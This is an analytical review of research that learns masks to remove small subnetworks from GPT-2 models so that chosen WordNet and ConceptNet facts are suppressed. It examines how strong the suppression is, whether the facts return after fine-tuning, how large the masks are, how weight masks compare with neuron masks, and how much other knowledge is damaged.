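Suppression does not grow or shrink steadily with model size. A single run on "representation" accounts for much of the figure for GPT-2 large. Perplexity rose by 23,685 in that run, compared with an average of about 2,200 in the other five. The typical probability of the correct word there was about 0.004%, only twice what it would be if the model spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. In one run on GPT-2 medium, the mask failed to suppress the "communication" facts and left them slightly more likely than before.

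The XL results are the most persuasive of the four because the model starts with better predictions, removing random weights barely affects it, and the target facts became less probable in every run. Even in the weakest run, their typical probability fell to less than 40% of its former value. But six runs per model are too few to tell whether facts are easier to suppress in larger models or some searches went better than others.

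### What GPT-2 small knew before the removal

GPT-2 small ranked the correct word only about 45th on average for the WordNet facts, so it may not have known many of them in the sense of answering correctly. It did know something in the sense of having learned an association. The right answers in the "communication" set had a typical probability of 1.0%, about 500 times the 0.002% chance level of an even spread over the vocabulary. Removing the subnetwork reduced this to about 250 times chance. For the "magnitude" set, the probability fell from about 170 times chance to 20 times. Most of the masks therefore weakened the association but left it well above chance.

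An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because "location" is a common English noun that fits after "is a" in many sentences, whether or not the subject is a region. A fairer comparison would put an unrelated subject into the same sentence and measure how far the probability of "location" drops. Without that comparison, part of the 1.0% may reflect how well the word suits the template. The prompts also allow many reasonable completions. Someone who knows that a region is a location might complete "A region is a" with "part" or "place", so a low probability does not prove ignorance either.

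It is harder to tell from these experiments how often removing a subnetwork turns a right answer into a wrong one, because Bayazit and colleagues do not report how many facts had the correct word ranked first before the removal but not after. Even that count would not show that the knowledge is gone, since the model might still give the answer in a different question format or after reasoning step by step.

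Work on newer models illustrates how much knowledge can remain when a model answers wrongly. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their methods finds directions in the feed-forward activations that belong to a concept and removes them from the weights. Afterwards, the model answered 11% of open questions about the concepts correctly, down from 67%. On questions with four options, it answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The erasure would look much more complete than it was if judged by open questions alone.

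### Training the model on questions after the removal

Removing more weights at random does not seem to bring suppressed facts back. Bayazit and colleagues did this to GPT-2 small in steps of 0.5%, and the target facts did not recover noticeably. Training is a harder test because it can reorganise the remaining weights.

The researchers used CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option questions that its makers built from ConceptNet. Of the 1,221 test questions, 572 had a correct answer that was a single token, and for 363 of these the researchers could identify the ConceptNet fact behind the question. They learned a mask that suppressed these facts, a much larger target set than the 11 to 40 facts of the main experiment, and removed the subnetwork from GPT-2 small. Then they trained the remaining model on the benchmark's training questions in three ways:

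- Head tuning adds a small classifier that reads the model's final output vector, and trains only this classifier.
- LoRA keeps the model's own weights frozen but trains small additional matrices in every block.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights. The removed weights start at zero but can grow back.

The table gives accuracy on the 363 questions, averaged over three seeds. The last three columns show the percentage-point difference from the intact model after the same training.

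| Training | Intact model | Random mask | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.19% | −3.21 | −6.61 | −14.42 |
| LoRA | 48.67% | −1.75 | +1.28 | −3.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.79% | +2.39 | +1.47 | −3.60 |

With head tuning, the weight mask lowered accuracy to 22.77%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The model gave about 52 fewer correct answers out of 363 with the weight mask, and about 12 fewer with the random mask. The weight mask was trained only on plain statements such as "A boat is designed for sailing", so its effect evidently extends to questions with quite different wording. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the masks affect more than a handful of memorised sentences.

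Head tuning, however, is a poor test of whether the loss is lasting, because the network stays frozen and cannot relearn anything. The result shows that a new classifier can no longer recover the answers from the final vector, but some of the information may remain in earlier layers or in weights that no longer affect the output.

When LoRA gives the network that opportunity, most of the effect disappears. On a test of 363 questions, the weight mask reduced the number of correct answers by about 14 and the random mask by about 6. With accuracy near 45%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.6 percentage points. The 2.2-point gap between the masks is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, and the paper doesn't report the spread over its three seeds, which might show whether the gap is real.

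The 6-point gap between the weight mask and the random mask makes the result for full fine-tuning look clearer than it is, because 2.39 of those points come from the random mask raising accuracy. Removing weights at random is unlikely to have taught the model anything, so this gain probably shows how much results can vary by chance.

Any damage that remained after full fine-tuning was not specific to the suppressed facts. The weight mask lowered accuracy by 5.14 points across all 1,221 questions. On the 858 questions that the mask was not meant to affect, accuracy must have fallen by about 5.8 points, more than it fell on the 363 questions about removed facts. Bayazit and colleagues report an average drop of 7.3 points on the filtered questions across the three kinds of training, but head tuning accounts for two thirds of that.

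Neuron masks show the same contrast between frozen and trainable networks. They lowered performance by 6.61 points under head tuning, but the masked model did slightly better than the intact one after the other two kinds of training. The researchers suggest that the knowledge either survived the removal or came back during fine-tuning, and they cite earlier work on relearning in support.

A second experiment divided the 363 questions at random into two halves with no facts in common. The researchers learned one mask for each half and tested both masks on both halves. If the masks remove particular facts, each should mainly harm its own half. The results for head tuning were as follows, again as differences from the intact model:

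| Removed before head tuning | Half 1 | Half 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask learned for half 1 | −15.11 | −6.95 |
| Random mask of equal size | −1.75 | −8.00 |
| Mask learned for half 2 | −7.28 | −9.93 |
| Random mask of equal size | −2.30 | −6.22 |

The mask for half 1 worked as intended. It lowered accuracy on its own questions by 13 points more than a random mask did, and was no worse than random on the other half. The mask for half 2 was much less selective. It lowered accuracy by 3.7 points more than random on its own half and by 5.0 points more on half 1, whose facts it was not meant to suppress. Each half contains only about 180 questions, so 3.7 points correspond to seven answers.

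With LoRA, each learned mask lowered accuracy on its own half by about 2 points more than the random mask did, a difference of three to four answers. Bayazit and colleagues report that a mask lowered accuracy on its own half by an average of 3.6 points more than on the other half. That average covers six comparisons, and the two with large differences both involve the mask for half 1. In the larger of these, under full fine-tuning, the random mask also lowered accuracy on half 1 by 5 points more than on half 2, so much of the difference between the halves was unrelated to the targets.

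### Whether removed facts return

Retraining a model on the ability it lost works quickly. It is a much more direct route than training on CommonsenseQA questions, which were not designed to restore the removed facts. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to find and label names in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half and trained the models again on the same task.

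The F1 score of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, dropped from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found. After the recovery, neurons in the middle layers did much of what neurons in the last layers had done before. Many of these middle-layer neurons had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

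This experiment shows that a model can rebuild an ability after losing half its neurons. It is less clear whether any of the old ability survived, because the retraining data contained the right labels. The original training took only three passes, so recovery in two is not obviously faster than learning from scratch. The pruning was also less well targeted in another model, DistilGPT2, than the DistilBERT figures suggest. Removing the highest-ranked neurons lowered DistilGPT2's F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

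Researchers can separate recovery from new learning by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. If the facts are independent, the training cannot teach the answers to the test, so any improvement must come from what the weights still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy this way. They tested several common methods that fine-tune a model to forget information from pretraining, in cases where the model kept its other abilities. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) obtained similar results by retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten material, and most of the models also regained knowledge when retrained on harmless content.

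The facts also need to be independent when testing masks. Training GPT-2 on half of the "fruit" set would be a poor test of the other half, since learning that champagne is a wine may help with other facts about wine. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had this problem with edits to facts about sport. Retraining on half of the facts restored 100% of the accuracy, and the researchers discounted the result. On a set of separate facts, the same procedure recovered at most 7%, whichever part of the model they had edited. They concluded that 20 steps of retraining were too weak a test to prove that the facts were gone.

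Even a clear recovery of forgotten facts needs a baseline. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares the edited system with one that never learned the facts but received the same further training. The study uses knowledge graph embeddings, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. For GPT-2, the equivalent baseline would be a new model trained on text that never implies a region is a location, and producing such text seems infeasible.

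Relearning speed is a more practical measure. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies a network that learned an artificial grammar and then, through further training, stopped using some of its rules. Soon after the rules vanished from its output, the network could relearn most of them much faster than a network with random weights could. After much longer training, it had lost this head start. Perplexity measured straight after a removal cannot distinguish these two stages.

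*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on sentences in the same format as the forgotten ones can bring answers back, even if the sentences concern different entities, whereas sentences about the same entities in another format do not. By that standard, CommonsenseQA was a weak test, since its questions look nothing like the statements used to train the masks. Fine-tuning on the control facts, which share the targets' format but none of their entities, would be a stronger test. If it lowered the perplexity of "A chart is a map" again, the mask would have suppressed the fact rather than erased it.

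Some evidence also suggests that recovery can simply undo the removal. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks in which researchers can read the learned logical clauses from the weights. Training on unrelated clauses restored an erased clause, and the weights moved back almost exactly along the direction in which the erasure had shifted them.

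A mask might do better than these methods because it deletes weights instead of changing many of them slightly. The closest evidence on targeted removal in recent models is *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained invented people's personal details into known weights of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They removed some of the details, then fine-tuned the models on questions about other people. They asked for each of 100 removed email addresses up to 200 times and counted an address as leaked if the model gave it even once.

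The attack recovered few addresses when removal was confined to the weights that had learned them. Two existing methods, which try to locate the responsible parts of the model before editing them, leaked a large share of the addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, a method that did not try to locate the information resisted the attack as well as removal confined to the right weights. Targeting the right weights therefore seems to help, but it was not always necessary.

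When removal is restricted to part of the network, knowledge left elsewhere can help the model recover what was erased. The masks for GPT-2 left the token embeddings and the lower half of the blocks untouched. Suslik and colleagues tested the role of embeddings by fine-tuning their edited models on a few paragraphs about each erased concept. In Llama, two earlier methods that change only later parts of the network had reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to 23% and 37%, and the fine-tuning brought it back to 70% and 76%. When the researchers also removed the concept from the embeddings of related words, accuracy recovered only to 47% and 52%. With their best combination, it rose from 29% to 35%. This may matter less for WordNet facts than for Harry Potter, since "chart" has many ordinary uses and "Hogwarts" has almost none.

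Deleting weights does not guarantee permanent forgetting either. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that concepts can be revived in image generators after the weights associated with them are pruned. The mask searches on GPT-2 give another reason to expect this. Different seeds found almost entirely different weights for the same facts, so removing one subnetwork leaves the others mostly intact. Fine-tuning might then need only small changes to make the model rely on them. The LoRA results are consistent with this explanation, but Bayazit and colleagues did not test it directly by measuring the perplexity of the target facts again after training.

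## How small the removed subnetworks are

After the removal of a WordNet subnetwork, GPT-2 small keeps 98.6% of its maskable weights on average. The missing 1.4% amounts to about 595,000 weights. To see why, let $d$ be the length of the model's vectors and $L$ its number of blocks. Each of the four attention matrices in a block holds $d^2$ weights and each of the two feed-forward matrices holds $4d^2$, so a block has $12d^2$. The masks cover half of the blocks:

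$$n = \frac{L}{2}\cdot 12d^2 = 6Ld^2$$

For GPT-2 small, with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, $n$ is 42.5 million. The table applies this value of $n$ to the sparsities Bayazit and colleagues report. They round the sparsities to a tenth of a percentage point, so each count in the table could be off by about 21,000.

| Target set | Facts | Share removed | Weights removed | Weights per fact | Range over three runs |
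|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 11 | 1.6% | 679,000 | 62,000 | 297,000 to 1,104,000 |
| communication | 16 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 21,000 | 297,000 to 425,000 |
| change | 13 | 1.6% | 679,000 | 52,000 | 382,000 to 849,000 |
| statement | 16 | 1.8% | 764,000 | 48,000 | 340,000 to 1,571,000 |
| location | 19 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 22,000 | 382,000 to 510,000 |
| representation | 12 | 1.9% | 807,000 | 67,000 | 510,000 to 1,232,000 |
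| magnitude | 12 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 35,000 | 297,000 to 595,000 |
| fruit (ConceptNet) | 36 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 9,400 | 255,000 to 382,000 |
| sun (ConceptNet) | 36 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 9,400 | 297,000 to 425,000 |
| swimming (ConceptNet) | 40 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 10,600 | 340,000 to 510,000 |

The number of weights per fact is an average and doesn't measure how many weights any single fact depends on. The ConceptNet masks are among the smallest, even though they target two to three times as many facts as the others. If every fact had its own group of weights, they would be the largest.

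Larger masks do not suppress the correct word more. On WordNet, the two largest masks, "representation" and "statement", roughly halve its probability. The "location" and "magnitude" masks are about half that size, but they cut the probability to a fifth and an eighth of its original value, respectively.

The 595,000 removed weights are only about 0.5% of the parameters in GPT-2 small, but removing that many at random is enough to raise perplexity on the WordNet control facts from 73 to 88. The number is also large compared with the information in an answer. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes less than 16 bits, half the storage of a single 32-bit weight. The model also has to recognise the subject and the kind of sentence, which takes more than 16 bits, but 20,000 weights per fact is still far more than a compact record would need.

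### Why the share can shrink while the count grows

For GPT-2 XL, the average sparsity is 99.3%, so the masks remove 0.7% of the weights they cover. The number of weights removed depends on the number of blocks, which the paper gives as 42, although the model OpenAI released has 48. The parameter count supports 48, since 48 blocks with vectors of 1,600 numbers, plus the embeddings, come to 1.56 billion parameters, whereas 42 blocks would come to 1.37 billion. The upper 24 blocks hold 737 million maskable weights, and 0.7% of them is about 5.2 million. If the masks had covered only 21 blocks, half of 42, the count would be 4.5 million.

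The next table compares the four models on the three sets of facts that all of them share.

| Model | Maskable weights | Average share removed | Average count | Smallest and largest set average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 42 million | 1.2% | 0.5 million | 0.3 and 0.8 million |
| Medium | 151 million | 3.6% | 5.4 million | 0.8 and 7.9 million |
| Large | 354 million | 1.8% | 6.4 million | 1.4 and 14.5 million |
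| XL | 737 million | 0.7% | 5.2 million | 4.4 and 5.9 million |

From the small model to XL, the number of maskable weights grows 17-fold and the share removed falls by a little less than half, so the number of removed weights rises tenfold. The share better measures how much of the model is removed, but the number matters more for inspecting the removed weights one by one, which is much harder in XL.

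Among the three larger models, the average number of weights removed stays between 5 and 6.5 million, even though the number of maskable weights grows nearly fivefold. This doesn't show that these facts take a fixed number of weights, because the averages combine very different counts. In GPT-2 large, the masks for "communication" remove ten times as many weights as those for "location". A mask can also be small because it fails to suppress the facts. The smallest masks in GPT-2 medium are the ones for "communication", and one of those two runs did not suppress the facts at all.

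### Small is not the same as smallest

The search penalises the number of removed weights, which favours small masks but does not guarantee the smallest possible one. Showing that a mask contains no unnecessary weights would require restoring its weights, singly and in groups, and finding that suppression weakens each time. Even then, a smaller mask made of different weights could exist, and 42 million weights allow too many combinations to check them all.

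Several results suggest that the published masks are larger than they need to be. Of the masks from the three runs on the "statement" facts, the largest is more than four times the size of the smallest. Bayazit and colleagues set no limit on sparsity when choosing a checkpoint, so they may have passed over smaller masks that met all their criteria. Masks trained without the suppression loss had no facts to remove, but they still removed 0.5% of the weights, or about 212,000. If ordinary masks contain a similar group of weights, that group would make up more than a third of the average WordNet mask.

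Without the loss that protects the control facts, the search removed 0.2% of the weights, about 85,000. Perplexity rose by 21,141 on the target facts and by 1,698 on the control facts. With the full objective, on the same three sets, the search removed 1.4% of the weights, and perplexity on the target facts rose by 378. A much smaller mask can therefore suppress the targets if the other facts do not matter. The size of a normal mask seems to depend mostly on how hard it is to suppress the target facts without harming the others, and much less on how many weights the target facts occupy.

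Some weights may have been removed to offset the side effects of removing others. When the researchers put weights back at random, in steps of 0.1%, the model at first got worse at the control facts and at WikiText-2. It recovered only as it came close to its original state. They attribute this to the mask slightly overfitting the texts it was trained to preserve. If so, the removals balance one another, and the count of removed weights includes those that keep the balance.

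### Restricting the mask to fewer layers

The most direct evidence that the search misses smaller solutions comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Bayazit and colleagues varied which blocks of GPT-2 small the mask could apply to, using four sets of facts and two seeds. The counts in the table were calculated from their percentages.

| Blocks open to the mask | Share removed | Weights removed | Rise, target facts | Rise, control facts | Rise, WikiText-2 | Valid checkpoints per run |
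|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 4.4% | 3.7 million | 243 (−27 to 1,254) | 11.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Top 9 | 2.7% | 1.7 million | 670 (−9 to 2,120) | −1.4 | 1.0 | 76.9 |
| Top 6 | 1.4% | 595,000 | 870 (39 to 2,665) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 104.1 |
| Top 3 | 0.8% | 170,000 | 1,185 (62 to 4,787) | 4.2 | 0.4 | 103.2 |

The percentages understate the drop in the count because their denominator also shrinks. From the first row to the last, the count falls to less than a twentieth of its initial value, while the percentage falls to less than a fifth.

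The researchers read the results as confirmation that other knowledge depends on representations in the lower layers, so masking those layers does collateral damage. This may be part of the explanation, but the search over all twelve blocks also missed better masks that were available to it. It could have produced any mask confined to the top three blocks by removing nothing from the other nine. The masks from the top three blocks removed far fewer weights, suppressed the targets more and did less damage to the controls. Searching all twelve blocks gave worse results, perhaps because there were four times as many mask entries to determine and because random removals in the lower blocks disrupt everything above them during training.

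The researchers searched the top six blocks in their standard setting. Searching three blocks gave similar results, but they preferred to cover more of the model. With three blocks, they would have reported a sparsity of 99.2% instead of 98.6%, with slightly more damage to the control facts. The size of the subnetwork therefore depends partly on which blocks the researchers searched.

### Single weights or whole neurons

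The result also depends on whether the mask removes weights or neurons. The next table compares the two kinds of mask on GPT-2 small and includes the removal of the same number of neurons at random.

| Facts | What is removed | Share removed | Rise, target facts | Rise, control facts | Rise, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Learned weights | 1.4% | 591 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| WordNet | Learned neurons | 4.7% | 716 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
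| WordNet | Random neurons | 4.7% | 24 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Learned weights | 0.9% | 636 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Learned neurons | 5.1% | 22,422 | 71.9 | 5.4 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | 5.1% | 111 | 70.4 | 11.2 |

Neuron masks remove three to six times as much of the model as weight masks do. They also raise perplexity on the target facts more, far more on ConceptNet but only slightly more on WordNet. On WordNet, weight masks lower the rank of the correct word further, by 321 places compared with 289 for neuron masks.

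The harm to the control facts is much greater. On WordNet, it is nearly three times the harm from removing the same number of neurons at random. On ConceptNet, it is about the same as for random removal, so the learned masks there do not disproportionately remove neurons important to the control facts. On both datasets, the harm to general text is about half that from random removal.

The neuron masks hardly vary in size. The averages for the seven WordNet sets all lie between 4.5% and 5.0%, whether the set has 11 facts or 19. This suggests that the method determines mask size more than the facts do.

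Bayazit and colleagues suspect that neuron masks are less selective because of superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction across many neurons. This would explain why neurons are often polysemantic, and removing one would damage every feature it helps represent.

A weight mask can be more selective than removing whole neurons. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and "chart" activates only the first input while "boat" activates only the second. Zeroing the first weight stops the neuron's response to "chart" but not to "boat", whereas zeroing the neuron would stop both.

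Now suppose that "chart" sets the neuron's inputs to 1 and 1, "boat" sets them to 1 and −1, and the incoming weights are 1 and 0. The neuron's total input is 1 for both words, and zeroing its only nonzero weight stops it responding to either. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would separate the two words, giving 0 for "chart" and 1 for "boat", but a mask cannot produce those weights because it can only keep a weight or set it to zero.

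Superposition is a plausible explanation, but the experiments do not test it against simpler ones. Coarse units might do more damage just because each removal takes out hundreds of weights. One could check this with a mask over random groups of weights, drawn from the same matrix and as large as a neuron's group. If these groups worked as badly as neurons, the size of the unit would be enough to explain the damage. If superposition is the cause, removing a single neuron from the mask should hurt specifically those control facts on which that neuron is active. One could also compare models with different amounts of superposition, since a neuron mask should do more harm when more features share each neuron.

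The search settings also matter. In the trial of different loss weights, Bayazit and colleagues also trained neuron masks on two sets of facts. Tripling the weight on the WikiText-2 loss produced masks that removed 3.3% and raised perplexity by 298 on the target facts but only 3.9 on the control facts. Tripling the weight on suppression instead raised perplexity on the control facts by 44.7. None of the checkpoints counted as valid, and two runs per setting are too few for a firm conclusion. But the main experiments used a single set of loss weights for both kinds of mask, which may have suited weight masks better.

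Other results also suggest that neurons can be a workable unit for masking. When the researchers removed only the neurons that three masks for the same facts had in common, 2.7% of the total, perplexity rose by 64 on the target facts and by 3.5 on the control facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used masks over neurons and attention heads to suppress single facts in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

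### Where the removed weights lie

Bayazit and colleagues also mapped the removed weights in GPT-2 small for "communication", "location" and "representation". They measured density, the share of each part of the model that the mask removes. Density was highest in blocks 7 and 12, the first and last that the mask could affect, and within those blocks it was higher in attention than in the feed-forward network. Much of it was concentrated in attention head 10 of block 7 and attention heads 1 and 9 of block 12. The value matrices consistently had a higher density than the query and key matrices.

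The feed-forward matrices hold two thirds of the maskable weights, so attention has to be twice as dense to contribute the same number of removed weights. Attention can therefore have the higher density without containing most of the removed weights. Density also doesn't measure influence, since a few large weights can matter more than many small ones. Restoring only the attention weights, and then only the feed-forward weights, would show which removals cause the suppression, but the researchers restored weights only at random.

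The concentration in the value matrices suggests that the masks change the information the attention heads pass on from words such as "chart" more than they change which words the heads attend to.

Block 7 may stand out simply because it is the earliest block that the mask can alter, so a change there passes through every later block. If the search had covered the top nine blocks, a shift in density to block 4 would point to an effect of the boundary, while density that stayed in block 7 would mean the block itself is special. The layer experiment provides masks that could settle this, but the published maps cover only the standard setting.

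The pattern was similar for all three sets of facts and across seeds, although the individual weights mostly differed. It therefore shows where such masks tend to act, but it can't be used to distinguish one set of facts from another.

The researchers found no complete row or column among the removed weights, so the masks do not switch off any input or output of a matrix entirely. They take this as a challenge to the common view that interventions have to work on whole neurons. The masks were large enough to include whole neurons, since 595,000 weights would cover the complete outgoing rows of about 770 of the 18,432 neurons in the upper half. But a mask can disable a neuron without removing its whole row. Once the mask has removed the neuron's most influential weights, removing the rest changes little, and the penalty on size favours keeping them.

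### Components as another unit

Work from 2026 offers a unit that is neither a single weight nor a neuron. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term is a component that responds to one direction in the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to the output, $u_c$. Components can separate the two words in the example above, which a mask could not do. The weights (1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which responds only to "chart", and (0.5, −0.5), which responds only to "boat". Removing the first pair leaves (0.5, −0.5), the weights that the mask could not produce.

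The method learns the components together with a function that predicts which of them matter at each position in a text. Training minimizes the number predicted to matter, while requiring that the model's output be preserved when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to disrupt it most. This is stricter than the test for a weight mask, which only involves removing everything the mask selects at once. If two components cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing just one changes it, and Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

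When applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method produced 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever in use. On average, 205 mattered at a given position. This figure cannot be compared directly with the size of a mask, because it counts the components needed for the whole prediction, including its grammar, and a single component can spread over every entry of its matrix. It also somewhat understates how many components are needed. When the model ran on only the components that mattered, its predictions were only about as good as the original model's had been after 12% of its training. The case studies cover pronouns, closing brackets and the prediction of emotions rather than relational facts.

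Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended the idea to GPT-2 small. They split its 72 matrices into 442,368 components and tied each one to a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations. To test how precisely one can edit a model this way, they removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all others. In one matrix of GPT-2 small, the ratio was 0.04, which was 3.1 times as high as after removing random components. In one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, it was 0.05, or 6.7 times as high as after random removal. By this measure, the other features still changed far more than the chosen one in both cases.

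Their closest example to factual knowledge is a pair of components in the feed-forward network of one block. One responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox, and passes its signal to the other, which is active in texts about news in general. This is an association between contexts rather than a fact with a right answer. One could test whether components separate facts better than weights do by learning a mask over the components with the same losses and comparing the damage to the control facts. In the upper half of GPT-2 small, this mask would cover about 221,000 components instead of 42.5 million weights.

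## Whether only the chosen facts are affected

A removed subnetwork can be small and still damage much more than the target facts. It is specific if removing it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. Nobody can check all other behaviour, so a claim of specificity is only as strong as the list of things the researchers checked. For the fact "A chart is a map", the list should include at least:

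- general text, such as a passage from Wikipedia
- unrelated facts in the same format, such as "A crate is a kind of box"
- other facts about charts
- other facts whose answer is "map"

Bayazit and colleagues measured damage to general text and to unrelated facts. They dropped every triplet that shares an entity with any target set from their control facts, so these could not reveal damage to other facts about charts or other facts with the answer "map".

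### Damage to general text and unrelated facts

The researchers measured the damage using control facts they had held out of training. They used 50 facts from WordNet, each with a different head and a different answer, and 606 from ConceptNet, covering 16 relations. The table shows the average changes in perplexity after removing the weights selected by a learned mask and after removing the same number of weights at random.

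| Model and target facts | Control facts, before | Learned mask | Random mask | WikiText-2, learned mask | WikiText-2, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, seven WordNet sets | 73.2 | −0.2 | +14.6 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Small, three ConceptNet sets | 172.3 | +2.8 | +14.6 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Medium, three WordNet sets | 37.5 | +2.5 | +9.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Large, three WordNet sets | 31.3 | +3.2 | +2.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
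| XL, three WordNet sets | 30.8 | +3.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

In GPT-2 small, the learned masks do far less damage than random ones, even though they suppress the target facts much more. But the WordNet average of −0.2 combines runs ranging from −7.0 to +4.0, so rises and falls cancel out, as they can among the 50 facts within a run. An improvement is also a side effect, since the mask was meant to leave these predictions unchanged. In later work on masks, Elhelo and colleagues count a change in either direction as collateral damage.

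The ranks show slightly more damage. The correct word for the WordNet control facts fell by an average of 1.4 places from a starting rank of 9.7, compared with 2.7 places after random removal. An average of 1.4 places across 50 facts is a total of 70, so a single badly damaged fact could account for the whole drop.

Fifty facts are also too few to detect rare damage reliably. If a mask destroyed 2% of the model's other IsA facts, a random sample of 50 would contain none of the destroyed facts 36% of the time.

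The results were less favourable in the larger models. In GPT-2 large, the learned masks harmed the control facts about as much as random masks did. In XL, random removal did almost no harm, while the learned masks raised perplexity on the control facts in all six runs, by 1.2 to 4.7, with an average rise of about 10%. Perplexity on the target facts rose far more, about eightfold, but the search in XL still picked weights that matter more to other facts than randomly chosen weights do.

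The rule for choosing checkpoints may contribute to this. Its strictest round allows perplexity on the control facts to rise by 5 for every model. That is 7% of the starting perplexity in GPT-2 small but 16% in GPT-2 XL, so the limit allows proportionally more damage in a better model.

Masks are also less specific when combined. For three WordNet sets, Bayazit and colleagues removed, at the same time, the weights selected by masks from three random seeds. Perplexity on the control facts rose by 44.9, compared with 0.7 for a single mask, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 4.7, compared with 0.4. A mask that spares the control facts when applied alone can therefore still remove weights that those facts need when other weights are missing.

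### Searches with one loss left out

The researchers repeated the search on GPT-2 small, leaving out one loss at a time to see what each contributes. They used three target sets and two seeds. The table gives the average changes in perplexity, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Loss left out | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +378 (74 to 835) | +1.6 (−0.7 to 4.0) | +0.5 |
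| Control facts | +21,141 (16,886 to 25,472) | +1,697 (1,335 to 2,180) | +0.2 |
| WikiText-2 | +260 (−2 to 402) | +9.0 (−3.6 to 25.1) | +25.9 |
| Suppression | −7.2 (−11.9 to −3.7) | −3.2 | +0.2 |

Without the control-fact loss, the typical probability of the correct word on the control facts falls from 1.4% to 0.06%. The mask flattens predictions after IsA sentences in general, which this loss normally prevents. The target facts still suffer much more than the controls, so the mask does more than disable the whole format. The search may have found something particular to the targets, or the mask may have overfitted to the few sentences used in every training step.

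Perplexity on WikiText-2 barely changed despite this damage, so it is a poor test of whether other facts survive. Perplexity is averaged over every token in the text, and few of those tokens complete a statement about what something is. If removing a subnetwork made one token in every thousand a hundred times less likely, perplexity would rise only from 37.7 to 37.9.

Leaving out the text loss instead raises perplexity on WikiText-2 from 37.7 to 63.6, although these masks remove only 0.8% of the weights. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that, without the maintenance losses, the search suppresses the facts by suppressing general abilities. The results support this well for the control-fact loss but less well for the text loss, because leaving out the text loss did more damage without suppressing the target facts any further. In one run, the target facts even became slightly more likely.

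A simpler explanation is that nothing protected the weights that matter only in longer text. The fact prompts are a few words long, whereas the WikiText-2 chunks have 512 tokens, so attention across hundreds of tokens could break down without affecting the control facts. One could check this by measuring whether the damage is worse late in a chunk than at its beginning.

Without the suppression loss, the model gets slightly better at both the target and control facts. The researchers think that the mask overfits somewhat to the control facts and that the gain extends to the targets. The same gain may hide some of the damage in the main results. On these three sets, control perplexity changes by −3.2 without suppression and by +1.6 with it. Suppressing the targets therefore seems to raise control perplexity by about 5 points, and the gain from training on the format offsets about two thirds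 of that. This estimate is rough because the masks trained without suppression are also smaller.

### Other wordings

Bayazit and colleagues tested both the target facts and the control facts on 20 other wordings. They changed the words for the relation and the form of the two entities but kept the sentences grammatical. Perplexity on the target facts rose by only 15% to 28%.

The masks for the three target sets changed perplexity on the control facts by +3, −33 and −7, at most 1.4% of the starting value. (Neuron masks were much less stable, with changes from −325 to +655.) The masks therefore still affect the target facts more than the controls when the wording changes, and the researchers say the test does not alter their conclusions.

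The control facts' stability on the new wordings is weak evidence that the mask preserved them, because the model barely expressed them in those wordings before masking. Their perplexity started at 2,368 on average, compared with 73 for the held-out control facts in their original wording. At a perplexity of 2,368, the typical probability of the correct word is 0.04%. That is still about 21 times chance, but it had little room to fall. The target facts also started at a very high perplexity on the new wordings.

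Bayazit and colleagues suggest that some changes on the control facts are smaller for new wordings than for the original ones because of the high starting perplexity. A better test would use two wordings of each fact on which the model does about equally well, training the mask on one and measuring the effect on the other. This would exclude many facts, but for the rest it would show whether the mask had suppressed the fact itself or only one wording of it.

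### The closest facts are missing

The researchers dropped control facts that share an entity with a target because they wanted a single control set that would work for all the target sets and would not contain statements that conflict with suppressing a target. This is sensible for training, but they could have left these facts out of the training loss and still measured the effect on them afterwards.

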